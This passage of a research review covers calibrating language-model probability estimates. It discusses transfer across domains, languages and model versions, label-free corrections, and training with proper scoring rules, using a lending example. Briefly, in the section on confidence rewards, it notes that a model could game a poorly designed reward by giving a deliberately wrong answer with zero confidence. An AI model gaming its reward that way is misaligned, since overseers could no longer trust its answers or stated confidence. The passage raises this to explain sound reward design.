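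Neither remedy helped when the researchers applied corrections fitted in one real domain to another. To estimate the weights, they trained a classifier to tell old questions from new ones by their words. A question that looks equally likely to come from either set gets a weight near 1, and one that looks typical of the new set gets a higher weight. But the classifier usually separated the two sets perfectly, so no old question resembled the new ones, and after rescaling all the old questions had nearly equal weights. Importance weighting therefore had the same average Brier score as ordinary Platt scaling, 0.362.

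The EM adjustment left the Brier score worse than no correction in 49% of transfers, and in 59% with the second model's answers. The success rate differed between domains, but so did the relationship between the judges' scores and correctness, which label shift assumes stays the same.

A change in directional bias also breaks both assumptions. Suppose the same kinds of business apply and succeed as often as before, but the model rates them more optimistically when they write in Spanish. The average rating rises, so the EM procedure estimates a higher success rate and raises the ratings further. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without some assumption about what has changed, no method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled cases.

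### What about a hundred local outcomes improve

Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, used much more outside data. They trained a language model on 32,419 answers from seven other models to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. The trained model reads both the question and the answer, so it has far more information than a scalar map. Its ECE was 0.107 on new questions from the same sources.

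The researchers then excluded one group of subjects at a time from training and tested the model on the excluded subjects. Its ECE across them was 0.271. Fitting a Platt curve to about 100 labelled answers from the excluded group reduced this to 0.050, and isotonic regression, which needs more data, reduced it to 0.080. For four models whose answers were absent from training, using about 100 labelled answers from each reduced the average ECE from 0.259 to 0.076 with Platt scaling and to 0.058 with isotonic regression.

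The local labels did not fully restore performance. The model was also worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones on unfamiliar subjects, and a scalar map cannot correct that.

### From English to other languages

Translated items allow a cleaner test, because the same questions appear in every language. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave such items to 25 decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to output a probability for each option in a fixed list. On average, accuracy was 3.5 points lower outside English, but confidence was only 1.8 points lower. For each model, the researchers found the confidence cutoff above which 95% of its English answers were correct. Above the same cutoffs, 92.6% of answers were correct across 13 other languages and 90.0% in Tamil, so the error rate above the cutoff was twice as high in Tamil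 as in English.

They also fitted temperatures on English items and on items from each language. The table gives averages over the models and the 13 languages, in percentage points.

| Items used to fit the temperature | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.7 | 4.10 |
| 500 in English | −2.1 | 3.84 |
| 50 in the same language | +0.2 | 4.14 |
| 100 in the same language | +0.1 | 3.53 |
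| 500 in the same language | −0.03 | 2.92 |

In other languages, the temperature fitted on English turned overconfidence into underconfidence of nearly the same size. The correction might have been expected to be too weak, because the models were more overconfident outside English. One possible reason it was too strong is that the models were less confident in other languages to begin with, and a temperature changes moderate confidence more than extreme confidence. With T = 1.5, for example, a confidence of 0.99 falls by 3.5 points and one of 0.90 falls by 8.8. For two models built on Qwen3.5, the English temperature nearly tripled ECE, from 4.8 to 13.6, and even 500 local items left it at 8.9.

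Fitting the correction on 50 local items brought the average error close to zero but did not improve expected calibration error (ECE). The average is taken over many random draws of 50 items. A lender has only one draw, and a correction fitted to it may overshoot or undershoot.

Du and colleagues also found a problem with translating old cases to get labels in a new language. The models' overconfidence grew by 1.9 points relative to English on human translations, but did not grow on translations by a language model. Accuracy on the same questions was higher with the language model's translations in all 23 combinations of test and language. A lender that machine-translates its English applications into Tamil would therefore probably underestimate the model's errors on applications by Tamil speakers.

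The lender could spread its labels across languages from the start. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, trained probes, which are simple regressions on a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would solve a mathematics problem. Their main example, Qwen3-4B, solved 71.6% of the problems in English and 14.5% in Swahili. Across nine other languages, a probe trained on 2,100 English problems ranked problems almost as well as probes trained in each language, but its ECE was 0.125, compared with 0.031 for those probes. A probe trained on the same number of problems, divided among ten languages, had an ECE of 0.043.

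Fitting a Platt curve to the English probe's scores, using labels from all ten languages, reduced the probe's ECE only to 0.099. The researchers used the same curve for every language, so it could not correct Swahili and French by different amounts. When they used the probes to choose which of several models should answer each problem, recalibration recovered about a quarter of the performance lost by training the probe only in English. The multilingual probe also ranked problems better than any recalibration of the English probe could.

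Similar languages do not necessarily need similar corrections. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a probe in French and tested it in five other languages. Its ability to rank answers generally declined with distance from French, but its calibration error (ECE) followed no clear pattern. They suggest that calibration suffers from label shift, since models answer correctly less often in some languages. Label shift cannot be the whole explanation, because on one set of questions Qwen3 8B was right 18% of the time in both French and Spanish, and the probe ranked answers equally well in both, but the probe's ECE was 0.12 in French and 0.20 in Spanish.

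### After a model update

A correction fitted to one version of a model can be wrong for a later one. In Wu and colleagues' test of scientific forecasting, both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 predicted dates that were too late, but subtracting GPT-4o's average error from GPT-5.4's dates would make them about 26 months too early.

Model updates do not move scores in a predictable direction. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was slightly stricter than Gemma 3, though the difference could be noise. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different justification for each.

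These scores are not probabilities, but the three kinds of change they illustrate would affect a lender too:

- If every score rises or falls together, a new scalar map can undo the change.
- If projects change places in the ranking, a scalar map cannot put them back. Even with Qwen, 37% of the top 30% of proposals changed after the update, though random variation between runs may explain part of this.
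- If the scores collapse to one value, a recalibration layer can only replace that value with the overall success rate.

A check in one subject or with one prompt may miss such changes. Mistral's scores collapsed on the proposals but not on computer code, and rewording the prompt partly restored their spread. Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version with about 200 scoring requests in the subject where it will be used. The measured shift also depends on the test cases. Gemma's was 0.30 standard deviations on specially constructed proposals but only 0.11 on ordinary ones.

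Other studies of updates also give reasons not to rely on averages or assume that newer models are better. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) finds that an update can raise average accuracy while making some answers worse, and that the model's confidence does not reliably identify which. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.6 Sol by asking each of 900 questions 50 times, and cites earlier work in which asking each question once missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed. In *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026), the newest of three Llama models matched human survey data worst, but the comparison used only 14 pairs of survey questions.

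The lender has one advantage after an update, which is that it can run old applications through the new model. It can then measure the change in average bias without any outcomes. For an application with outcome y, the difference between the two signed errors is

(new rating − y) − (old rating − y) = new rating − old rating

If the average rating for the same applications rises from 0.60 to 0.66, the average signed error has risen by six points, however the projects turned out. The estimate is precise because the randomness of the outcomes cancels. If the differences between ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points, 200 applications give a standard error of 0.7 points. The lender should still make this comparison separately for each industry, language and framing.

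This comparison shows how much the bias changed, but it shows the current size of the bias only if the lender already knew the old model's bias. The lender can also refit the whole correction to the new model's ratings of past applications with known outcomes, without waiting for new loans to resolve. However, those outcomes come only from projects the lender chose to fund, and they may reflect different economic conditions.

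## What can be corrected with no outcomes at all?

A lender that starts taking applications in Tamil has ratings from the first day, but it may wait years to learn which projects succeed. Afrin and Shihab give a short proof that, in the meantime, no procedure can guarantee calibrated ratings without some assumption about how ratings relate to outcomes.

Suppose all the new applications look the same and get the same rating, and either a quarter or three-quarters of the projects will succeed. The lender's old records and the new applications are identical in both cases, so any procedure returns the same corrected probability q. Its error is |q − 1/4| in the first case and |q − 3/4| in the second. The two success rates are 1/2 apart, so at least one of these errors is 1/4 or more. Choosing q = 1/2 minimizes the larger error, but it is still 25 percentage points too high in the first case and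 25 too low in the second. The lender can't tell even the direction of the error, and more applications don't help, because they look the same in both cases.

An assumption helps by ruling out some possibilities. If the lender knew that the success rate was between 55% and 65%, a corrected probability of 0.60 would be wrong by at most five percentage points. Averaging two framings assumes that the model overstates success and failure equally, and label-shift correction assumes that successes and failures still look as they did before. Other methods rely on a second model, the model's judgment of its own answers, or its response to an empty prompt. Each can miss a directional bias if its source of information is biased in the same direction as the model.

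### A second model that is already calibrated

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a strong but miscalibrated "primary" model with a weaker "reference" model, which it assumes is calibrated. In the paper's example, both models forecast whether investments will double in value. The reference always gives 50%. The primary gives 10% for half the investments (group A) and 70% for the other half (group B), an average of 40%. If the reference is calibrated, half the investments double, so we can tell without seeing any outcomes that the primary's forecasts are ten points too low on average.

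Two models are mutually calibrated if some pattern of outcomes would make them both calibrated. No such pattern exists here, because the overall rate would have to be both 40% and 50%. Kong and colleagues relate this to betting. Someone who bets against both models at their own odds, with one dollar at stake in each contract, gains 40 cents on each investment in group A and loses 20 cents on each one in group B, whether or not the investment doubles. The average profit is ten cents, minus a tiny payment to make the bets attractive.

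The method replaces the primary's forecasts with the closest set that could be calibrated if the reference is. Kong and colleagues call this step a projection. In the example, the corrected forecasts for the two groups must average 50%, and the closest such pair by squared error is 20% and 80%. As long as half the investments double overall, this correction lowers the Brier score by exactly 0.10² = 0.01, however the successes divide between the groups.

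The guarantee holds only on average, so some forecasts can get worse. If the true rate is 50% in both groups, group A's error shrinks from 40 points to 30, but group B's grows from 20 to 30.

Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement is possible exactly when the two models are not mutually calibrated. If they are mutually calibrated, some pattern of outcomes would make the primary model's forecasts correct as they stand, so any change could make them worse. Two models can conflict even when their average forecasts agree. If one gives restaurants 40% and dental practices 60%, and the other gives the reverse, they cannot both be calibrated.

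The method therefore can't detect a bias that the reference model shares equally with the primary model. Suppose the lender's model rates every project at 0.72 when 62% succeed. If the reference also gives 0.72, the method makes no correction. If the reference gives 0.80, the method raises the ratings to 0.80 and the bias grows from 10 points to 18. In general, the corrected forecasts have the same average as the reference's forecasts, and therefore the same average signed error.

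In Spiro's test on resolved forecasting questions, the effect of the correction would have depended on the reference model. With Claude Sonnet as the reference, GPT-4o's average signed error would have fallen from +0.118 to Sonnet's own +0.071. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the reference, it would have risen to +0.140. All three models leaned toward "yes", so using one as the reference for another could not have fully removed the bias.

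The reference doesn't have to be perfect. In the investment example, moving the average from 40% to 50% improves the Brier score whenever the true rate is above 45%, because the reference is then closer to the truth than the primary. Kong and colleagues also derive a general guarantee that weakens as the reference's calibration error grows. But measuring that error requires outcomes. They suggest relying on prior knowledge about the models, or using a small labelled set to choose the reference.

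### The base model as the reference

Several researchers use the base model as the reference for correcting its post-trained version. Post-training often makes a model overconfident in its answers, while the base model is less accurate but better calibrated on the same questions.

In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the base model to choose a temperature for the post-trained model. Simply choosing the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's on a set of unlabelled questions makes the post-trained model underconfident, because the two models sometimes have different top answers. If the base model's top answer is A and the post-trained model's is B, the base model's low probability for B may only reflect its weaker knowledge. Luo and colleagues prove that if the base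 model gives B a probability below 1/k on a question with k options, the best-fitting temperature for that question is infinite.

The method, DACA, therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. On a large set of exam questions, it reduced the ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7% to 8.6%, compared with 9.8% for a temperature fitted to labels. The reference model can also come from another family: with the base version of Gemma-3-12B as the reference, DACA reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

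Kong and colleagues compared DACA with their own method on three families of 8-billion-parameter models, using the base model as the reference and the post-trained model as the primary. They tested both methods on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions, and CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. The table gives ECE.

| Model and test | Base model | Post-trained model | After projection | After DACA | Temperature fitted to labels |
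|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, exams | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.099 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1, exams | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| Ministral 3, exams | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.091 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3, everyday knowledge | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.1, everyday knowledge | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.074 | 0.047 |
| Ministral 3, everyday knowledge | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.167 | 0.111 |

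Projection reduced ECE by between 47% and 87%, and in three of the six rows it did better than a temperature fitted to labels. It did worst with Llama 3.1, whose base model gave unusually many low-confidence answers. Kong and colleagues also tried a dummy reference that shuffled the answer options and gave each the same probability. This reference is calibrated but carries no information about the question, and it reduced ECE much less.

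*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the base model more directly. The post-trained model writes an answer, and the confidence score is the average probability that the base model assigns to each word or part of a word in it. For Llama 3.1, this reduced ECE from 0.173 to 0.031 on trivia questions, but only from 0.453 to 0.246 on a set of questions from web searches, where correcting most of the remaining overconfidence would have required labels.

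A second version of BaseCal avoids running the base model for every answer. It learns a linear map from the post-trained model's internal activity to the base model's, using only unlabelled questions. When Tan and colleagues trained it on one set of questions and used it on another, its ECE hardly changed on average. In the same test, the ECE of a temperature fitted to labels rose by an average of 0.089. A lender may still be unable to use BaseCal, because it requires access to the base model's output layer, which commercial services usually don't provide.

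All of these tests measured confidence in answers, not the probability of an event. The difference is especially important for BaseCal, because if the lender's model writes "72%", the base model's probability for that text shows how predictable the wording is and gives little information about the project. A lender could apply DACA to a forecast with two possible outcomes, but like any temperature scaling, it could not remove a directional bias.

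OptimismBench gives some evidence on whether base models also produce unbiased event probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama tested eleven base models, whose Skews ranged from −33.7 for Llama-3.2-1B to +16.1 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Halving a Skew gives the average signed error, so Llama-3.2-1B understated the probability of the outcome it was asked about by about 17 points on average, while the two Qwen3 models overstated it by about 8. Qwen3-4B had a Skew close to zero, at +0.4.

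The base version of Qwen3-8B, which appears in both studies, would be a poor reference even though its ECE on exam questions was only 0.031. Its Skew is +16.1, compared with +2.1 after post-training, so using it to correct the average of both answers would raise the overstatement from about one point to eight. With Llama-3.1-8B, the same correction would lower the overstatement from about eleven points to one, because the base model's Skew is +1.9 and the post-trained model's is +21.9. The lender could discover this difference by asking both models about inverted pairs, but it still wouldn't know whether the two models shared a coherent optimism.

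A weakness of this comparison is that Cho and Koshiyama asked for a written number in a fixed format, which base models are not trained to follow. The base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, and Mistral-Small-24B did so 11% of the time. The methods above use the probabilities a model assigns to words, which may be less biased than the numbers it writes. Even so, good calibration on exam questions is not enough evidence to trust a base model's forecasts.

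### Agreement with itself and judging its own answers

The base model may not be a good reference for answers either. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) found that confidence derived from base models was poorly calibrated for the reasoning models they tested. They replaced it with a check on whether a model agrees with itself.

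One method is to ask the model each unlabelled question twice and record a 1 if the two answers match and a 0 if they don't. These records then serve as the labels for isotonic regression, which maps an existing confidence score to the rate of agreement. After that, the model needs to answer each new question only once. This substantially improved calibration across nine models and five sets of mathematics and factual questions.

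The mathematical guarantee, however, is about agreement between answers. With enough questions, a confidence of 0.80 will mean that a second answer matches the first about 80% of the time. If that confidence is used to estimate correctness, the error can be as large as the remaining error in predicting agreement plus the gap between agreement and correctness. Zollo and colleagues show that agreement tends to rise with accuracy on their questions, but a stable directional bias also makes answers agree. If a lender's model predicts "success" in 90% of runs for projects that succeed 62% of the time, the method would give "success" a confidence of about 0.90.

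Another approach is to ask the model whether its own answer is correct. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, use this self-judgment to train the model while it is in use. Their method, SECL, works as follows:

1. The model answers a question and states its confidence.
2. The original version of the model separately estimates the probability that this answer is true, and does the same for several alternative answers.
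3. SECL turns these estimates into probabilities that sum to 100%. This step is needed because the model tends to affirm any answer it is shown.
4. If the result differs enough from the stated confidence, a small change to the model's weights moves the stated confidence toward it.

Each target is at most 7.5 points from the current confidence. For example, if the model's stated confidence is 90% and its self-judgment is 30%, the first target is 82.5%. To save computation, SECL starts a round of training only when the model's uncertainty about its next words suggests that the type of question has changed. It trained on 6% to 26% of the questions.

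On 2,000 questions about mathematics, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions, SECL reduced ECE by 56% to 78% in four small models. For Llama 3.2-3B, ECE fell from 0.170 to 0.050, below the 0.065 of the self-judgments it learned from. Before step 3, the self-judgments had an ECE of 0.161, so almost all of their advantage came from comparing the answer with alternatives.

Hedna and colleagues chose these four models because their self-judgments were better calibrated than their stated confidence. Checking whether this holds for another model requires known answers, so a lender with no outcomes would have to assume it.

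SECL was also tested only on answers. For a forecast, the alternatives would be success and failure, and the score in step 3 would depend only on the difference between the model's two estimates. If the model overstates both by ten points (overclaiming), the difference is unaffected. If it overstates success by ten points and understates failure by ten (coherent optimism), the difference is 20 points too large. Self-judgment can therefore correct overclaiming but not coherent optimism, as is also true of averaging two framings.

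### Subtracting a preference for one answer

A model may favor the word "yes", or option A, whatever the question is. Contextual calibration, a method from 2021, estimates this preference by replacing the question with something empty, such as "N/A". It divides each answer's probability on the real question by its probability on the empty one, then rescales the results to sum to 100%.

For a lender, the empty question could be a blank application. Suppose the model gives it a 0.60 chance of success. Contextual calibration then lowers a rating of 0.72 to 0.63. This is right if the true base rate is 50% and the extra ten points come from a bias toward the word "success". But if 60% of all applicants succeed, 0.60 is the correct answer for a blank application, and the correction creates a pessimistic bias. The model outputs 0.60 in both cases, so the lender can't tell which case applies without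 knowing the base rate.

Batch calibration uses real questions instead. It averages the model's scores for each answer over a batch and subtracts that average, so that the model favors no answer overall. This assumes the answers are about equally common. Suppose a hospital model correctly gives half its patients a 30% chance of dying and the other half 10%. Batch calibration would raise these to 66% and 34%.

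In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) avoid this problem by computing the average on a set of questions in which each answer option is correct equally often. They found that about 100 were enough. But building such a set requires knowing the correct answers, so the method isn't label-free. A lender would need about 50 projects known to have succeeded and 50 known to have failed, and it could also use those outcomes to fit a Platt intercept.

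The methods can help a lot when a preference is strong. On yes-or-no reading questions, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was right 59% of the time. Contextual calibration raised its accuracy by 12 percentage points, batch calibration by 27 and RBCorr by 29. On four-option exam questions in the humanities, where the same model had a much weaker preference, contextual calibration lowered accuracy by 10 points and the other two methods changed it by less than one point.

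These corrections rarely carried over to new settings. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. By that standard, 22% of transfers between question sets succeeded, compared with 10% between models and 10% between prompt formats.

Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, studied an extreme case in which a model gives the same answer to nearly every question. They had five models classify sentences, using various pairs of words as the two possible answers. When the words were "circle" and "square", all five models almost always chose "circle". Of 45 cases in which the models' word probabilities collapsed in this way, contextual calibration repaired 16. Batch calibration restored the balance between answers in all 45 and accuracy in 36.

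In the same study, the word a model preferred before it saw any worked examples matched the direction of its later collapse in 33 of 45 combinations of model and word pair. This is a rough measure of how well initial preference predicts later bias. In most of the other 12 combinations, the examples had reversed the preference. A lender that measures a model's preference with a blank form could likewise misjudge the direction of the bias once the prompt includes real applications.

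Both studies used test questions with equal numbers of each answer, so the assumption behind batch calibration was true by design. They measured which answer the model chose, not the probability of an event. The results show that these methods can remove a preference for a word, but not that the corrected probabilities would match how often projects succeed.

### Base rates and prices from outside the model

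Batch calibration is more useful if the lender replaces the assumed 50% with a real success rate. Suppose that a model rates half its projects at 0.72 and half at 0.42, as the always-high model from the first section does, and that government statistics show a 47% success rate for similar projects. The lender can look for the intercept b that makes the average corrected rating equal to 0.47:

average of σ(logit(rating) + b) = 0.47

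The solution is b = −0.44, which changes the ratings to 0.62 and 0.32. These match the true success rates, even though the lender has no outcomes of its own. Kong and colleagues' projection gives the same correction if the reference is always 47% and log loss replaces squared error.

A published base rate can substitute for labels because someone else has already recorded the outcomes. In Afrin and Shihab's proof, a published success rate of 25% would rule out the world in which 75% of projects succeed. A published rate can also make the estimate of bias more precise. The ratings in this example have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the average of 400 ratings has a standard error of 0.75 points. Using 400 outcomes instead of the published rate would give a standard error of about 2.5 points. The published rate adds its own uncertainty, but that may be small if it covers thousands of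 businesses.

One base rate can correct both framings, because a 62% success rate implies a 38% failure rate. The lender can compare the model's average answer to each question with the matching rate to detect both coherent optimism and overclaiming, then fit an intercept for each question.

Using a separate base rate for each industry can also correct opposite errors, such as ratings that are too high for restaurants and too low for dental practices. The lender will probably have more trouble finding base rates by language. It could assume that Tamil-speaking applicants succeed as often as other applicants in the same industry and region, but any real difference would become an error in the correction.

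The same is true of any mismatch between the businesses in the published statistics and the lender's applicants. If the published rate is 47% but only 42% of the lender's applicants succeed, the corrected ratings will be five percentage points too high on average. The gap could arise because the statistics predate a recession, because businesses that need loans are weaker than others, or because the statistics count a business as successful if it stays open, even if it misses loan payments. The lender has to judge the likely direction of the gap from what it knows about the two groups.

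A base rate also can't correct errors that cancel within a group. To correct those, the lender needs a reference that distinguishes between applicants. Kong and colleagues suggest simpler models built on structured data as one possible source of calibrated references. Many lenders already have a credit scorecard, which predicts repayment from facts such as income and past debts. If the lender fitted its scorecard to actual repayments, the scorecard may be less likely than a second language model to share the first model's directional bias. But it would still reflect only the applicants the lender accepted.

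Giving the model the base rate may not be enough. In Cho and Koshiyama's control items, the models only had to repeat the stated figure. With a loan application, the model must combine the base rate with other evidence, and the control items don't test whether it does that well.

Market prices can provide a separate reference for each event. On a prediction market, a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens and costs 62 cents implies a probability of about 62%. Few small businesses have prediction markets on whether they will repay, but prices of traded debt can give a rough default rate for an industry. Suppose investors lose 70% of their money when a borrower defaults, and they demand 7 percentage points more interest per year than on a safe loan. If the extra interest only covers expected losses, the implied default rate is 7/70 = 10% a year. If 2 of the 7 points are a reward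 for taking risk, the default rate is 5/70, or about 7%. A lender that ignores this reward will make its model too pessimistic about repayment.

Crowds can also share a model's bias. On technology questions, the human forecasters in Spiro's data leaned toward "yes" by almost the same amount as the language models, so adjusting the probabilities to match a reference with that lean would have left the models' bias almost unchanged.

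## Can the bias be removed inside the model?

A developer could train the model itself to output 0.62 for the lender's project. Every user would then get the corrected probability, including those with no outcome data. The model also reads the whole application, so it could learn to rate restaurants lower and dental practices higher, whereas a scalar map gives every application rated 0.60 the same correction. Ordinary post-training changes the bias a great deal but doesn't reliably reduce it. Training on known outcomes can correct it, at least for questions like those used in training.

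### What ordinary post-training does to Skew

Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models with their post-trained versions on the 60 English scenarios.

| Model | Skew before | Skew after | Change | Closer to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 | Yes |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 | No |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 | No |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 | Yes |
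| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 | No |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 | No |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 | No |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 | Yes |

Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. Two of the five Qwen models ended up farther from zero, although Cho and Koshiyama describe Qwen's post-training as compressing the bias. Across all eleven models, six ended up farther from zero. Post-training can evidently shift Skew by tens of points, but not consistently toward zero.

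If each pair were equally likely to move either way, the chance of all five Qwen pairs falling would be 1 in 32, and of all four Llama pairs rising, 1 in 16. But models in the same family share much of their training, so the nine pairs are closer to two independent observations than to nine. Unusable answers from the larger Llama base models and from Mistral's add uncertainty. Cho and Koshiyama report, however, that Llama's failures were unrelated to whether the question asked about the good or the bad outcome.

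Cho and Koshiyama suggest that the families differ because Llama 3's training rewards helpfulness, while Qwen's gives more weight to truthfulness. They say this hypothesis still needs testing.

The base model may matter as much as the post-training. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, found stronger cognitive biases in models trained to follow instructions than in base models. To find the source of such biases, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction data as well as their own. They then measured 32 biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. OptimismBench can't separate these two influences, because Llama and Qwen differ in both. Post-training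 a Llama base model with Qwen's method would help separate them.

### Rewarding the true probability

None of this post-training rewarded the models for matching event probabilities to outcomes. A developer can add such a reward with a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability. Suppose an event has a true probability p, the model states q, and the reward is minus the squared error. The expected reward is

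−[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, so the reward is highest when q = p.

Some rewards that look reasonable lack this property. If the reward were minus the absolute error, the expected reward for the lender's project would be −0.62 + 0.24q, which is highest at q = 1. A model trained with this reward would learn to output a probability of 100% when the true chance is 62%.

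Training on resolved forecasts usually works as follows:

1. The model reads a question, along with news from before a chosen date, and writes several forecasts.
2. Once the outcome is known, the training program gives each forecast a reward of −(q − outcome)².
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that forecasts with above-average rewards become more likely.

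A single outcome always rewards moving the forecast toward 0 or 1. After a success, for example, 0.80 scores higher than 0.72. The model can learn the right probability only from many similar cases. Of projects like the lender's, 62% succeed and 38% fail. At a rating of 0.72, the successes push the rating up with an average force of 0.62 × 2 × 0.28 = 0.35, and the failures push it down with an average force of 0.38 × 2 × 0.72 = 0.55. The rating falls until it reaches 0.62, where the two forces are equal.

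A seemingly minor detail can spoil this balance. GRPO, a common training method, also divides the rewards in step 3 by their standard deviation within the group. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive how this changes the probability that earns the most reward. For a yes-or-no question on which the forecasts cluster closely, their formula simplifies to

target odds = true odds × odds of the current forecast

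If the model has already reached the correct forecast of 0.62, the target is 0.73. The target rises with the forecast until both approach 1. Leaving out the division prevents this.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) saw this drift in practice in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were at most 10% or at least 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Many of the forecasts made with the division were exactly 0 or 1.

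### Results on forecasts and answers

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 generated ones. The model saw each question only once, because repeated exposure would have taught it the outcomes. They then tested it on 1,265 later questions.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training, average of seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
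| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Averaging seven forecasts probably accounts for some of the gain, since Yuan and colleagues found that averaging helps even without training. An earlier version, trained on only the 10,000 Polymarket questions, scored 0.199.

Ye and colleagues trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search for news as well as to forecast. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. They add up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, which gives higher scores than Turtel and colleagues' method. Some of the improvement came from finding better evidence rather than stating better probabilities. Neither a Brier score nor an ECE shows whether training removed a lean toward "yes".

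*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of reward to train a model's stated confidence in its answers. Ordinary training for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so claiming to be certain never lowers the reward. The paper subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence from this reward. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the reward for correctness, it could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

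On questions like those in training, the new reward reduced ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy stayed about the same (62.1% against 63.0%). For models trained on mathematics, ECE on maths problems fell from 0.26 to 0.10. When Damani and colleagues tested the first model on six unfamiliar sets of questions, its ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training. They also trained a separate model on labelled answers to predict whether each answer was right. This model, a recalibration layer that takes the question as input, did nearly as well, with an ECE of 0.07 on familiar questions and 0.24 on unfamiliar ones.

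### Training compared with a recalibration layer

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of the two approaches. In its benchmark, a model receives up to 16 experimental results and estimates the probability that a related hypothesis is true, for example that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene. The result of a held-out experiment determines whether the hypothesis is labelled true or false.

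The researchers trained Qwen3-30B on 32,000 cases from each of three areas of biology and called the trained models Ibis0. They trained two versions with a Brier reward to write a probability, one after reasoning and one without reasoning. They trained a third version, the classifier, with log loss to output a number directly.

Half the hypotheses were true, but Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and the untrained Qwen3 with reasoning gave average probabilities below 0.5, which is direct evidence of a downward bias. Training Qwen3 brought its average close to 0.5.

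Igoe and colleagues then applied Platt scaling to every model. In the table, the ranking score (AUROC) is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen true hypothesis above a randomly chosen false one.

| Model | Brier score | After Platt scaling | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.737 |
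| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.733 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.820 |

Platt scaling reduced the Brier score by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four models without this training, but by only 0.001 to 0.007 for the three trained ones. Training had already corrected almost all the error that a recalibration layer could correct.

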